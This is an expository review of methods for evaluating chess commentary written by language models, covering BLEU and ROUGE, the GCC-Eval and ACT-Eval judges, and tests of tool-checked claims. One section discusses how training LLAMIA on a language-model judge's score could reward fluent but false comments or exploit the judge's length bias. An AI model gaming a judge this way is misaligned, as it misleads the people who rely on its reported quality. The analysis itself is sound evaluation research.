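BLEU comes from machine translation. BLEU-1 is the share of the comment's words that also occur in the reference, where each word of the reference can match only once. BLEU-2 combines this with the share of pairs of neighbouring words:

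BLEU-2 = √(share of words × share of word pairs)

If the comment is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies its score by e^(1 − reference length / comment length). Without this penalty, a comment consisting only of the word "the" could get a perfect score.

ROUGE was developed to evaluate summaries. It measures how much of the reference appears in the comment, although many versions average this with how much of the comment appears in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

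In the ending won by Ke5, suppose the reference is "White takes the opposition and Black has to give way". Here are the scores of two other comments, each also ten words long:

| Comment on Ke5 | True? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Now the king will reach one of three key squares" | Yes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "Black takes the opposition and White has to give way" | No | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

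The comment about key squares is as sound as the reference, but the only word they share is "the". The false comment has the same words as the reference with the colours swapped, so it gets a nearly perfect score.

Word overlap with a reference is more useful for scoring translations than move commentary. Good translations of a sentence have the same content, so they tend to share words, but good comments on a move can be about different things. More references would help only if one of them covered the same point as the comment being scored, in similar words.

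The same thing happens with real comments. In one game from the study by Kim and colleagues, Black moves the queen to d3. The player's comment was "Exchanging rook will give more oportunities to attack the king and find the mate". The researchers' system wrote that the move supports the advance of Black's passed pawn on c3 and keeps pressure on White. Only four of the system's 29 words match the player's comment: "the" twice, "to" and "and". The misspelled "oportunities" could match only a comment with the same mistake.

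### Five sources of comments

Kim and colleagues, whose study appeared at a conference in 2025, had players rate comments on 50 moves from the GameKnot collection. Each move had one comment from each of five sources:

- **Forum reference:** the comment that a player posted on GameKnot.
- **GAC:** a small neural network that Jhamtani and colleagues trained on GameKnot comments.
- **GPT-4o:** OpenAI's language model, in the version available in 2024.
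- **GPT-4o with engine:** the same model with an engine's evaluation in its prompt.
- **CCC:** the researchers' own system, which also puts a short list of concepts in the prompt.

To find the concepts for CCC, the researchers used Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-written evaluation, to score 200,000 positions for features such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns. For each concept, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions and trained a linear classifier on a Leela network's internal activations to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average.

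CCC measures each concept before and after the move and gives GPT-4o the concepts that changed most. For the queen move to d3, those concepts were pawns, Black's passed pawns, and White's king safety. The prompt also lists every attack on an enemy piece, to stop the model from mentioning pieces that aren't on the board.

Each of the five players rated all 250 comments in about four hours, with the sources in random order. Besides correctness, they rated whether the comment kept to relevant points (relevance), covered all the critical ones (completeness), was clear, and read fluently. These are the averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

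| Source | Words per comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Fluency | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reference | 15.6 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GAC | 8.9 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 26.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CCC | 28.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

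CCC scored significantly higher than every other source, including the forum references, on four of the five measures. On correctness, CCC and the forum references differed by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Rewarding a system for resembling these references would therefore push it towards comments that players like less.

GAC had the highest correctness, but its comments are very short, and a system can score well on correctness by claiming very little. On the queen move to d3, GAC wrote "Black moves his queen to a safe square". None of the players could object to that, but it hardly explains the move. GAC's completeness was only 0.15.

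The correctness figures are averages of ratings on a three-point scale, so they also don't show what share of comments were correct. An average of 0.60 could mean that players fully accepted 60% of the comments and rejected the rest, or that they fully accepted 20% and gave the rest the middle rating.

When a comment was wrong, the players marked the kind of error. The rate of illegal moves and non-existent pieces was 20% with CCC, compared with 46% for GPT-4o alone, and the rate of tactical misunderstandings was 26% instead of 46%. But misunderstandings of long-term advantages stayed at 28%, and wrong evaluations of the move or position were about as common (34% and 32%). The added information seems to have reduced errors about what is on the board but not errors of judgement.

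The players may also have missed some errors of judgement in the comments. They had about a minute per page and instructions not to spend too much time on analysis. A club player can spot a missing bishop in a minute, but may well accept a wrong claim about a long-term advantage, especially if the comment is fluent.

### Do the scores match the players' ratings?

Kim and colleagues correlated each automatic metric with the players' ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

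| Metric | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| GCC-Eval | not scored | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

BLEU and ROUGE have almost no relation to correctness, and every one of their correlations with the other four measures is negative.

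Length probably explains part of this. A typical CCC comment has 28.5 words and a typical reference has 15.6, so at most 55% of the comment's words can match the reference. The players, however, rated the longer comments as more complete.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the calculation included the references. A reference matches itself perfectly, and the players gave the references low marks for completeness and fluency, so including them would lower the correlations. The negative values are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Even without the negative values, these results don't suggest that overlap measures the quality of a chess comment.

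### How GCC-Eval works

Kim and colleagues instead propose GCC-Eval, a metric adapted from G-Eval, which is a general method for scoring text with a language model. GCC-Eval scores a comment's relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency from 1 to 5. Each quality has its own prompt, which contains a definition, the steps to follow and the comment. All the prompts except the one for fluency also include the move and the position, written as a line of text.

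The prompts for relevance and completeness also include engine analysis. In the paper's example, Black gives check with a bishop on d2. The prompt lists the engine's score of 232 centipawns, the expected reply (the king goes to g3), the best move (the check itself) and a second move that is about as good. The prompts for clarity and fluency contain no engine analysis, since Kim and colleagues treat these as general qualities of language.

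The judge doesn't simply report one number. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and GCC-Eval uses these probabilities as weights:

score = Σ s × p(s), for s from 1 to 5

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the score is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. Taking only the most likely rating would give 4, the same as for a comment where the model gave 4 only a slightly higher probability than 3.

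GCC-Eval's scores correlate with the players' ratings at 0.40 to 0.56, far better than BLEU and ROUGE scores do. The limit that agreement among the raters places on these correlations is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much better a metric could do.

The correlations may also come mostly from differences between the sources. GAC comments average nine words and CCC comments 28, so a judge can rate a CCC comment as more complete without understanding either. Across the five sources, the players' average completeness rating correlates at 0.95 with GCC-Eval's average and at 0.94 with average word count. Five averages are too few for a firm conclusion, but word count would have been a useful baseline. Correlations within each source would show whether GCC-Eval can pick the better of two CCC comments.

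GCC-Eval also seems to favour comments by GPT models. The players rated GPT-4o's comments slightly less relevant than the forum references (0.49 and 0.52), but GCC-Eval gave GPT-4o 0.79 and the references 0.51. GCC-Eval's relevance scores were 0.22 to 0.30 higher than the players' for all three sources that use GPT-4o, and differed by only 0.01 for the other two. The two sets of averages may not cover the same moves, but one would expect this pattern from a judge that gives higher scores to text like its own, or simply to longer text.

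GCC-Eval does not score correctness, the quality on which GPT-4o's comments did worst. If the judge reliably detected false claims, those claims might still lower a comment's scores for relevance and completeness.

### High scores for false comments

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar and colleagues used GCC-Eval to score 500 comments from five generators and had a second system check each comment's individual statements with chess tools. In 264 of the comments, at least half of the checked statements were wrong. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these a relevance of 4 or more out of 5 (95% confidence interval 34.1–45.8%) and 25.0% a completeness of 4 or more (20.1–30.5%). One comment scored 4.9 although two of its three main claims were false and it mentioned none of the important ideas in the expert's analysis.

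The relevance figure depends partly on how relevance is defined. A judge could reasonably call the claim that Ng5 attacks Black's queen relevant because it is about the move, even though it is false. The completeness figure is harder to defend, since a comment that is at least half wrong is unlikely to cover everything critical in the position.

Hebbar and colleagues leave out two comparisons that would make the result easier to interpret. They don't report how often GCC-Eval gave high relevance scores to the other 236 comments. If it did so for 80% of them, its scores would be somewhat sensitive to errors, but if it did so for only 40%, they would hardly be sensitive at all. Hebbar and colleagues also didn't ask players to rate the 264 comments, and players might have called some of them relevant too.

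They also may not have tested the same metric. They describe GCC-Eval's judge as seeing a human reference comment, but the prompts that Kim and colleagues print contain only engine analysis. The write-up of the test also doesn't name the language model used as the judge, and a stronger model might have noticed more errors.

A good explanation for the failure is that the judge lacks the chess knowledge it needs. Kim and colleagues gave language models 1,000 positions with a checkmate in one move. GPT-4o found the mate in 56.4% of them, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 1.4%. When the prompt included the engine's best move, which was the mating move, both models were right more than 98% of the time. A judge that can repeat what the engine found may not be able to work out anything missing from the engine's output.

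Engine output leaves out most of what comments are about. Suppose a comment on Ng5 claims that the knight attacks Black's queen on d8. The engine would report a roughly level score and d5 as the expected reply, and neither shows that the claim is false. To reject it, the judge has to work out from a line of text which squares a knight on g5 attacks. Language models can fail even earlier. In one case from *Hallucinations on the Board*, Qwen3-32B used its entire output limit trying to work out which pieces stood on one row of the board and never reached the move it was supposed to explain.

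Newer models know more chess but still miss errors when judging commentary. GPT-5.4, without chess tools, missed 48% of the 29 claims that all four players in Hebbar and colleagues' study had confidently marked as incorrect.

### Training on the judge's score

Kim and colleagues suggest using GCC-Eval as a training objective in place of a human evaluator. Harini and colleagues did something very similar with LLAMIA, a system that feeds the internal numbers of a Leela network into a language model. GPT-4o scores LLAMIA's comments from 0 to 1, using a prompt that includes Leela's analysis and, for commentary on whole games, a human commentator's transcript. Harini and colleagues report this score as their main result for game commentary and also use it as the reward in the final stage of LLAMIA's training.

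In that stage, LLAMIA generates eight comments for each prompt and the judge scores them. Training makes comments that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the average is 0.7, a plain but true comment gets 0.6 and a fluent but false one gets 0.8, training makes comments like the false one more likely. If the same judge evaluates the finished system, the system's reported score also rises, so readers can't detect the problem from that score.

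The risk applies to any quality that the judge overrates. For whole games, GPT-4o rates relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not explicitly accuracy. For single moves, one passage of the paper lists accuracy among the rated qualities, while another lists clarity instead.

These are the results for commentary on whole games, with BLEU-2 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Judge's score | BLEU-2 |
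|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Leela's output as text | 0.55 | 38.0 |
| LLAMIA before training on the judge's score | 0.58 | 50.0 |
| LLAMIA after training on the judge's score | 0.75 | 58.0 |

Before this training, LLAMIA led GPT-5 by 0.03, which is within the margin of error. Afterwards it led by 0.20, so most of its lead on the reported metric appeared when it was trained on that metric. The comments may have improved, as they would from training on a good judge, or LLAMIA may only have learned to produce comments that the judge scores highly. The judge's score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and GPT-5 was not adapted to the judge.

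Harini and colleagues report BLEU-2 as a check that doesn't involve a language-model judge. It rose from 50.0 to 58.0 during the same training, so LLAMIA didn't drift from human wording in order to raise its GPT-4o scores. This gives some reassurance about the style of the comments but little about their truth, since a false comment can get a nearly perfect BLEU score. All the transcripts also come from one YouTube channel, so a system can raise its BLEU score by learning the presenter's phrases.

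Another result suggests that both scores reward repeating the engine's output. A fixed three-line template, which states how much the move loses, the engine's preferred line and the best alternative, got 29.4 on BLEU-2 and 0.31 from the judge. GPT-5 without an engine got 27.0 and 0.23. The template probably did well with the judge because it repeats analysis already in the judge's prompt. Its information is correct, but it explains no more than the engine does.

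The paper's other safeguard is a study with 12 players rated at least 1700. For each of 15 positions, the players compared a comment by LLAMIA with one by a version of LLAMIA that receives Leela's output only as text. They preferred LLAMIA's comment in 72.2% of the 180 comparisons and had no preference in 10%. They also rated LLAMIA's comments higher for accuracy (4.3 against 3.2 out of 5) and insight (4.2 against 2.5).

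This is good evidence that LLAMIA is better than the text-only version, but both systems were trained on the same judge's score. If that training made both more fluent but less accurate, the comparison wouldn't show it. A more informative test would have players compare LLAMIA's comments from before and after the final training stage, without telling them which is which.

The judge and the players agreed fairly well about which comments were better (kappa 0.62), but the judge tended to give longer comments higher scores (correlation 0.31). Harini and colleagues call this a systematic length bias and adjusted for it when they measured agreement. But as they describe the training, the reward was the judge's unadjusted score. Reporting the average length of comments before and after training would show whether LLAMIA learned to exploit the bias.

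In a further test, the players read a comment and then estimated who stood better. On complex positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's at 0.69 after LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after the text-only version's, 0.20 after those of an untrained language model with access to Leela, and 0.15 without any comment. This test guards against fluent but misleading comments better than the preference test does, because such comments would lower the correlation. However, there were only five complex positions, and a reader can estimate the score correctly from a comment that gives the wrong reasons for it.

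Bhaskar and colleagues use a language-model score more narrowly, to measure the coherence of QUEEN's explanations, and evaluate its moves separately. If coherence means that the sentences fit together, a language model should be better at judging coherence than completeness, because coherence takes less chess knowledge to judge. But a coherent explanation can be false. For example, "White's bishop on c4 blocks the e-file, so the rook cannot reach Black's king" is coherent but false, because c4 is not on the e-file.

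## Checking claims and counting the expert ideas covered

A program that tracks the pieces can reject the claim that a bishop on c4 blocks the e-file. Hebbar and colleagues built their evaluation method, ACT-Eval (AtomiC and Tool-augmented Evaluation), around such checks. GPT-5.4 still judges each comment, but it must look up facts with chess tools. It then counts how many of the expert's ideas the comment contains, which no program that only tracks the pieces can do.

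### From a comment to single facts

In the first stage, GPT-5.4 splits the comment into atomic claims, following the same rules as for gold atoms. Claims about an alternative move go into a separate list, and the judge checks them against the position after that move. For example, if a comment says that Nd5 would have attacked a bishop, the claim isn't false just because White played something else.

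An atomic claim from a generated comment can still contain several facts, which the paper calls sub-claims. In the paper's example, a comment claims that Qe4 "centralizes the queen" and creates two threats, since the queen attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter the enemy position along the e-file. The judge checks each part:

| Sub-claim | What the tools return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qe4 centralizes the queen | The queen went from b1 to e4 | Holds |
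| The queen attacks the bishop on b4 | b4 is not among the squares the queen attacks | Fails |
| The queen prepares to enter along the e-file | A pawn on e5 blocks the file | Fails |

Only one of the three sub-claims holds, and a single failure is enough for the judge to mark the whole atomic claim incorrect.

The second verdict is a matter of fact. b4 and e4 are on the same row, so the comment must have overlooked a piece between them. The third is more debatable, because "prepares" refers to the future and the pawn on e5 might be exchanged. The judge's instructions are to accept a plan if its next step is possible in the resulting position. GPT-5.4 therefore had to decide what counts as possible before it could use the tool's answer to reach a verdict.

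### Looking up the answers

The judge has more than 15 tools. Some report which piece stands on a square, which moves are legal, or how many pieces attack and defend a point. Others play out a sequence of moves or ask Stockfish to compare two moves. The judge must call at least one tool and choose the right position to examine. For example, it needs the position after Bg5 to check that the move pins a knight, but the position before Bg5 to check that the move is strong.

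The instructions also define some ambiguous phrases. "Must" means that all other moves lose, not that the others are illegal. "Wins a piece" refers to the material balance after the recaptures. The judge should call a claim false only if a tool result contradicts it, so "correct" often means "not refuted". The judge does not count claims that the tools cannot decide, such as that a bishop stands on its most active square. A model can therefore lower its error rate by writing vaguely.

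One tool needs care because it tests whether Black can play two moves in a row by sampling three random legal replies for White in between. Suppose a comment says that White cannot stop Black's plan, but one of White's 30 legal replies does stop it. Three different random replies will include that one 10% of the time, so a judge that looks only at the samples will usually accept the false claim. The judge can avoid this by querying the engine for White's best replies, but it has to choose to run that query.

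In the last stage, GPT-5.4 compares the comment's claims with the gold atoms. An atom counts as covered if at least one claim expresses the same insight, even in different words or only in part.

### Scoring one comment by hand

Three of ACT-Eval's four metrics are simple shares:

sub-claim error rate = sub-claims that fail / sub-claims the tools can check

factual precision = atomic claims found correct / atomic claims the tools can check

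atomic recall = gold atoms covered / all gold atoms for the position

Take the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 4.Ng5 again, with this invented comment:

> Ng5 attacks the pawn on f7 a second time and also hits Black's queen. Black can play d5, which blocks the bishop's line to the pawn, and White can reply exd5. White has not castled yet. Ng5 is an energetic move!

| Atomic claim | Sub-claims that hold | Verdict |
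|---|---|---|
| Ng5 attacks f7 a second time and attacks the queen | 1 of 2 | Incorrect |
| After Ng5, Black can play d5, which blocks the bishop's line, and White can take the pawn | 3 of 3 | Correct |
| White has not castled | 1 of 1 | Correct |

The last sentence of the comment contains no fact about the board, so it is not counted. The error rate is 17% (one in six sub-claims fails), and the precision is 67% (two in three atomic claims are correct).

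The earlier version of this example has four gold atoms: the double attack on f7, the reply d5, the blocked line, and the knight's later attack on the bishop from a5. The comment contains the first three, so its recall is 75%.

However, the paper describes the judge as matching "verified" claims to the gold atoms. If "verified" excludes claims that failed the check, the comment gets no credit for the double attack, because the same sentence contains the mistake about the queen. Recall would then be 50%. A study using this metric should specify which rule it follows.

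The remark about castling is true but doesn't help explain the move. Neither metric penalises irrelevant true statements, and removing this one would lower precision to 50% and raise the error rate to 20%.

### Few wrong facts, many wrong claims

When GPT-5.4 wrote comments with access to the tools, only 9.2% of its sub-claims failed, but its factual precision was 59.4%. The main reason is that an atomic claim fails if any of its sub-claims fails. If each sub-claim independently has a 9.2% chance of failing, an atomic claim with k sub-claims is correct with probability 0.908^k, which is 91% for one sub-claim, 75% for three and 62% for five.

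For 40.6% of claims to fail when only 9.2% of sub-claims are wrong, each claim would need about five sub-claims if the errors are independent, more than the three in the Qe4 example. Even if the errors aren't independent, claims would need at least 4.4 sub-claims on average (40.6 / 9.2). Both estimates assume that a claim fails only when one of its sub-claims is wrong.

A likely explanation is that the printed instructions group facts by sentence. In one of their examples, a single sentence about a bishop move yields five facts. Precision may therefore be closer to the share of sentences without an error than to the share of correct facts.

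A claim can also fail for other reasons. The judge checks stated relations between facts, so "Ng5 is strong because White has not castled" could fail even if both halves are true. A sub-claim that the tools cannot check might also stop a claim from counting as correct, although it wouldn't raise the error rate. The paper doesn't report the average number of sub-claims per claim, a figure that would show how much each of these reasons matters.

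### How many points a bad move costs

The fourth metric, move-quality F1, measures whether a comment recognises a bad move. This requires a label for every move. Centipawns alone give a poor one because, as Lichess explains, losing 300 of them is a major blunder in a level position and nearly irrelevant in a won one. ACT-Eval therefore converts the engine's score with the Lichess formula, here as a percentage:

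Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

The centipawn scores are from the point of view of the player who moves. The Win% lost by a move is the Win% after the engine's best move minus the Win% after the move played.

A move that loses 100 centipawns lowers Win% by 9.1 points in a level position (from 50.0 to 40.9), but by only 3.8 points when the player is ahead by 600 centipawns (from 90.1 to 86.3).

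The contributor who fitted the formula's constant to human games describes the work in *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022). He used 75,000 data points from Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* points out that the curve therefore underestimates how often grandmasters win from a given advantage in slow games. The curve probably overestimates how often intermediate players, whom ACT-Eval's comments address, win from the same advantage.

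ACT-Eval labels a move good if it loses up to 10 points, an inaccuracy if it loses 10 to 20, a mistake if it loses 20 to 30, and a blunder if it loses more than 30. These labels don't match the ones players see on Lichess, although Hebbar and colleagues say they used the site's thresholds so that they would.

The forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* quotes the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from Lichess's code. The code applies them to a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Another thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, quotes an older version of that scale, and *Lichess Game Analysis Model* gives the current version, which has the same form. Because the scale is two units long, a drop of 0.1 is 5 percentage points, not 10.

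Lichess's move labels confirm this. A user in the thread *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights* lists a black move that raised White's score from +0.81 to +2.84. Black lost 17 points, and Lichess called the move a blunder. It called a loss of 13 points a mistake and a loss of 5.7 an inaccuracy, and it did not flag a loss of 4.3. By ACT-Eval's thresholds, the first two moves are inaccuracies and the other two are good.

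The table also shows what the thresholds mean in centipawns when the position is level, rounded to the nearest 5:

| Label | ACT-Eval, points of Win% | In centipawns | Lichess, points of Win% | In centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10–20 | 110–230 | 5–10 | 55–110 |
| Mistake | 20–30 | 230–375 | 10–15 | 110–170 |
| Blunder | over 30 | over 375 | over 15 | over 170 |

ACT-Eval leaves out the 60 moves it labels inaccuracies and counts 41 of the other 265 as bad. By Lichess's thresholds, all 41 are blunders and the 60 excluded moves are mistakes or blunders, so the benchmark would have 101 bad moves. Leaving out doubtful cases is reasonable, but a high score on this metric only shows that a model can recognise very bad moves.

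### Spotting the bad moves

F1 combines two shares. Its precision is the share of moves called bad that really were bad, and its recall is the share of bad moves that the comments called bad. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × bad moves caught / (moves called bad + bad moves)

ACT-Eval counts a comment with no verdict as right if the move is good and wrong if it is bad. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model that never criticised a move would be right about 224 of the 265 moves (84.5%), even though its F1 would be 0.

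Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad and was right about five of them. There were 41 bad moves in total, so its F1 was 2 × 5 / (39 + 41) = 12.5% (95% interval 2.7–22.8%). Picking 39 moves at random would have found six bad ones on average. Calling every move bad would have given an F1 of 26.8%, higher than either GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (22.2%) achieved without tools.

With tools, GPT-5.4 called 43 moves bad, including all 41 that were, and its F1 rose to 97.6% (93.6–100%). This is less impressive than it looks because one of the tools returns a move's loss in win probability, the quantity that defines the labels, so GPT-5.4 only had to look up the answer and report it. Hebbar and colleagues also interpret the rise as better use of engine evidence, not better chess. The metric also doesn't measure whether the reasons are right, so a comment that correctly identifies a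 blunder gets full credit even if its explanation is absurd.

Even with tools that could provide the answer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 50.0% (27.6–68.4%). Gemini may not have used the engine, since tool use was optional, or it may have explained a move without mentioning that the move was bad.

Gemini's figures also don't fit the stated sample. It caught 45.0% of the bad moves, which is possible if there were 20 bad moves and it caught nine, but not if there were 41. DeepSeek V4 Pro's figures have the same problem. Both models were probably scored on fewer positions, so their F1 scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's.

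### What the tools repaired

The benchmark's 325 items consist of 125 positions with gold atoms and 200 pairs of a position and a move. Hebbar and colleagues generated the pairs with Maia-2, a program that predicts human moves. They chose positions where Maia-2 predicted a more than 10% chance that a player rated 2000 would play an inaccuracy, and paired each position with the engine's best move and with the predicted error.

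Six models wrote comments on these moves, two of them (Alibaba's Qwen3 models) only without tools and with their reasoning mode switched off. All figures are percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Tools | Sub-claim error rate | Atomic recall | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 22.0 (19.9–24.1) | 44.6 (37.9–51.4) | 53.9 (50.6–57.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 9.2 (7.8–10.6) | 44.0 (37.0–50.9) | 59.4 (56.3–62.4) |
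| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 20.8 (18.8–22.8) | 45.3 (38.5–51.9) | 55.3 (52.4–58.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 13.4 (12.1–14.8) | 58.3 (51.8–64.6) | 56.4 (54.0–58.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 10.8 (8.7–13.0) | 58.2 (51.7–64.6) | 74.3 (70.6–77.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 7.5 (5.6–9.5) | 60.9 (53.7–68.2) | 74.1 (70.0–78.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | 36.7 (33.3–40.1) | 30.1 (23.9–36.6) | 40.5 (37.0–44.1) |
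| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 14.4 (12.6–16.3) | 57.2 (50.2–64.2) | 57.1 (53.9–60.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 44.1 (40.7–47.4) | 16.0 (11.8–20.6) | 24.7 (22.0–27.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 55.5 (52.2–58.7) | 13.9 (9.3–18.9) | 22.0 (19.0–25.2) |

The tools lowered the error rate of every model that had them, and more than halved it for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. They mostly removed errors that a lookup can prevent, such as a piece on the wrong square or an illegal move. The remaining errors were mainly tactical. Models misjudged whether an idea worked, missed a defence, or called a reply forced when it wasn't.

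Factual precision hardly changed for Claude and Gemini, and rose by only 5.5 points for GPT-5.4. Except with DeepSeek, then, tools do little to help a reader know which statements to trust in full. Models with tools may put more facts in each claim, for example by quoting the engine's lines, which would make each claim more likely to contain an error.

Recall rose by 27 points for DeepSeek and 13 for Claude but stayed about the same for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. No model covered more than 60.9% of the gold atoms. No tool reports the point of a move. An engine's line may include the decisive capture, but the model still has to identify that capture as the subject of the comment.

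These recall figures also seem to cover almost only good moves. The 200 generated pairs should include 100 predicted errors. These pairs contain 59 of the benchmark's 60 inaccuracies, and adding the 41 bad moves gives exactly 100. If the predicted errors include all the bad moves, none of the 125 positions with gold atoms has a mistake or a blunder. The benchmark would then not measure whether a model covers an expert's reasons why a move is bad, which is often what a learner most needs.

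The models wrote their comments using the same kind of tools and the same engine version, Stockfish 14.1, that the judge later used to check them. If Stockfish misjudges a position, the comment and the judge's verdict will contain the same mistake, and the error rate won't include it. The engine's search depth is unclear because the paper gives a depth of 18 for all tool calls in one place, but 22 for writing comments and 20 for checking them in another.

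### Comparing the judge with players

Four players checked 50 atomic claims without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge had marked 70% of the claims incorrect, and the players agreed with those verdicts 83–94% of the time. They agreed with only 14–57% of its "correct" verdicts, or roughly two to eight of about 15 claims.

Part of this gap comes from the grading rules. The analysis counts a player's "mostly correct" rating as incorrect, while the judge accepts informal wording and anything the tools don't contradict. But the judge also missed clear errors. Of the 29 claims that all four players confidently rejected, it accepted six (21%), though this is much better than the 14 that GPT-5.4 accepted without tools.

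Overall, the judge agreed with a player 74.5% of the time on average. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this is within the range for pairs of players, who agreed with each other 73–91% of the time. However, the players rejected roughly 80% of the claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. The separate agreement rates for accepted and rejected claims are therefore more informative.

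These checks suggest that the comments contain more errors than the results show. The judge accepted 59.4% of GPT-5.4's claims when the model wrote with tools. If players confirmed 14–57% of those claims and overturned 6–17% of the rejections, the model's factual precision would be somewhere between 11% and 41%. The sample is much too small to correct the results this way, and it mixes claims from several models, but it is a good reason not to read 59.4% as the share of claims a player would accept.

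The judge also rejects some valid claims. According to one comment, once Black's knight moves to c6, White cannot prevent it from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several White replies, found that the knight could still reach b4, and marked the claim incorrect, although this result supported the claim. Gemini, which Hebbar and colleagues tested as a second judge, checked the pawn move a3, which guards b4. It found that a3 makes White's position substantially worse, and accepted the claim. The tools had returned correct information to both judges.

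The two judges scored the same comments, all written with tools, on 225 positions:

| Comments by | Error rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Error rate, Gemini as judge | Recall, GPT-5.4 as judge | Recall, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% | 56.9% | 46.0% |

Both judges rank the models in the same order by error rate, and GPT-5.4 doesn't rank itself first. The gaps between models vary more, with Gemini leading GPT-5.4 by 2.0 points under one judge and 9.6 under the other. Each judge also found fewer errors in its own model's comments than the other judge did. This could be favouritism, or a model may interpret words such as "forced" the way it uses them. Either way, error rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

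The judge was also stricter about recall than the two players who marked coverage for 25 comments (0.33 on average, against 0.41 and 0.47). This may be because it gave no credit for ideas in failed claims, as with the double attack on f7. The players only had to decide whether the comment mentioned the idea.

The study's best recall, Gemini's 60.9%, depends heavily on who does the counting. With Gemini as judge, it is about 52%. Players would put it at 69–75% if the gap between judge and players was the same on the other positions.

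### What a recall score leaves out

The paper illustrates recall with a position in which Black plays Qh4+. The gold atoms are that this check forces White's king to g1 and that Black can then win White's queen with Rxg2+. The rook's capture gives check and opens the diagonal from Black's queen to White's undefended queen on e7. A comment that describes this sequence gets a recall of 100%.

A second comment calls Qh4+ the strongest move. It says Bh3 allows mate by Qxh3, and that after Kg1 Black has a huge attack with threats such as Qh2+. Hebbar and colleagues consider the comment's claims defensible and its verdict right, but its recall is 0 because it never mentions Rxg2+. That score seems fair for the second atom, since winning the queen is the point of the move.

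The first atom is less clear. White has only two legal replies to the check, Bh3 and Kg1. The comment shows that Bh3 leads to immediate mate, so it implies, without using the word "forced", that the king has to go to g1. The judge's instructions accept partial coverage, so a lenient reader might give credit for this. With only two gold atoms, giving credit raises recall from 0 to 50%. Recall is very coarse when a position has only two or three atoms, so a study should report how many each position has.

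The gold atoms for each position come from a single expert source, so a model with low recall may have missed the point or found a different one. Only a strong player who reads the comment can tell which. Models can still be compared by their average recall over many positions, as long as none of them happens to share the annotator's preferences.

Recall also doesn't penalize length. A comment can cover every gold atom and also include 20 true but useless remarks about where the pieces stand. These remarks would raise its factual precision, as the sentence about castling did, but a learner would have to find the two important sentences among them. Reporting the number of words and claims per comment next to the scores would show such padding. Players could also mark which of the true claims they would keep.

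Hebbar and colleagues validated ACT-Eval only on chess. They say other domains need both a program that can check some claims and expert annotation for the rest. Go has both to some extent. A program can verify an atari, and KataGo can estimate how many points a move loses, but claims about sente would be harder to check.

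## Testing explanations on new positions and on players

Atomic recall gives no credit for a sound reason that the annotator left out. Two kinds of test avoid this problem because they need no expert text. Researchers can check whether the idea in an explanation still separates good positions from bad ones several moves later. They can also give the explanation to a player and measure whether the player's moves improve. The experts' role is then to check whether the test scores agree with their own judgement.

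### Positions after the better and the worse move

Press and Golubev took 100 master-game positions in which exactly one move keeps an advantage of at least 75 centipawns. They compared that move with an alternative that scores at most 50 centipawns and is at least 75 centipawns worse.

Stockfish then plays both sides after each of the two moves, continuing for at least six plies and stopping at the first quiet position, in which neither king is in check and no piece is obviously about to be captured. Without this rule, it could stop in the middle of an exchange, when one side is a knight ahead only because the other has not yet recaptured. From the quiet position, the program branches into several continuations of up to 12 more plies. It keeps 12 positions in which the better move's advantage persists (positives) and 12 that follow the worse move (negatives).

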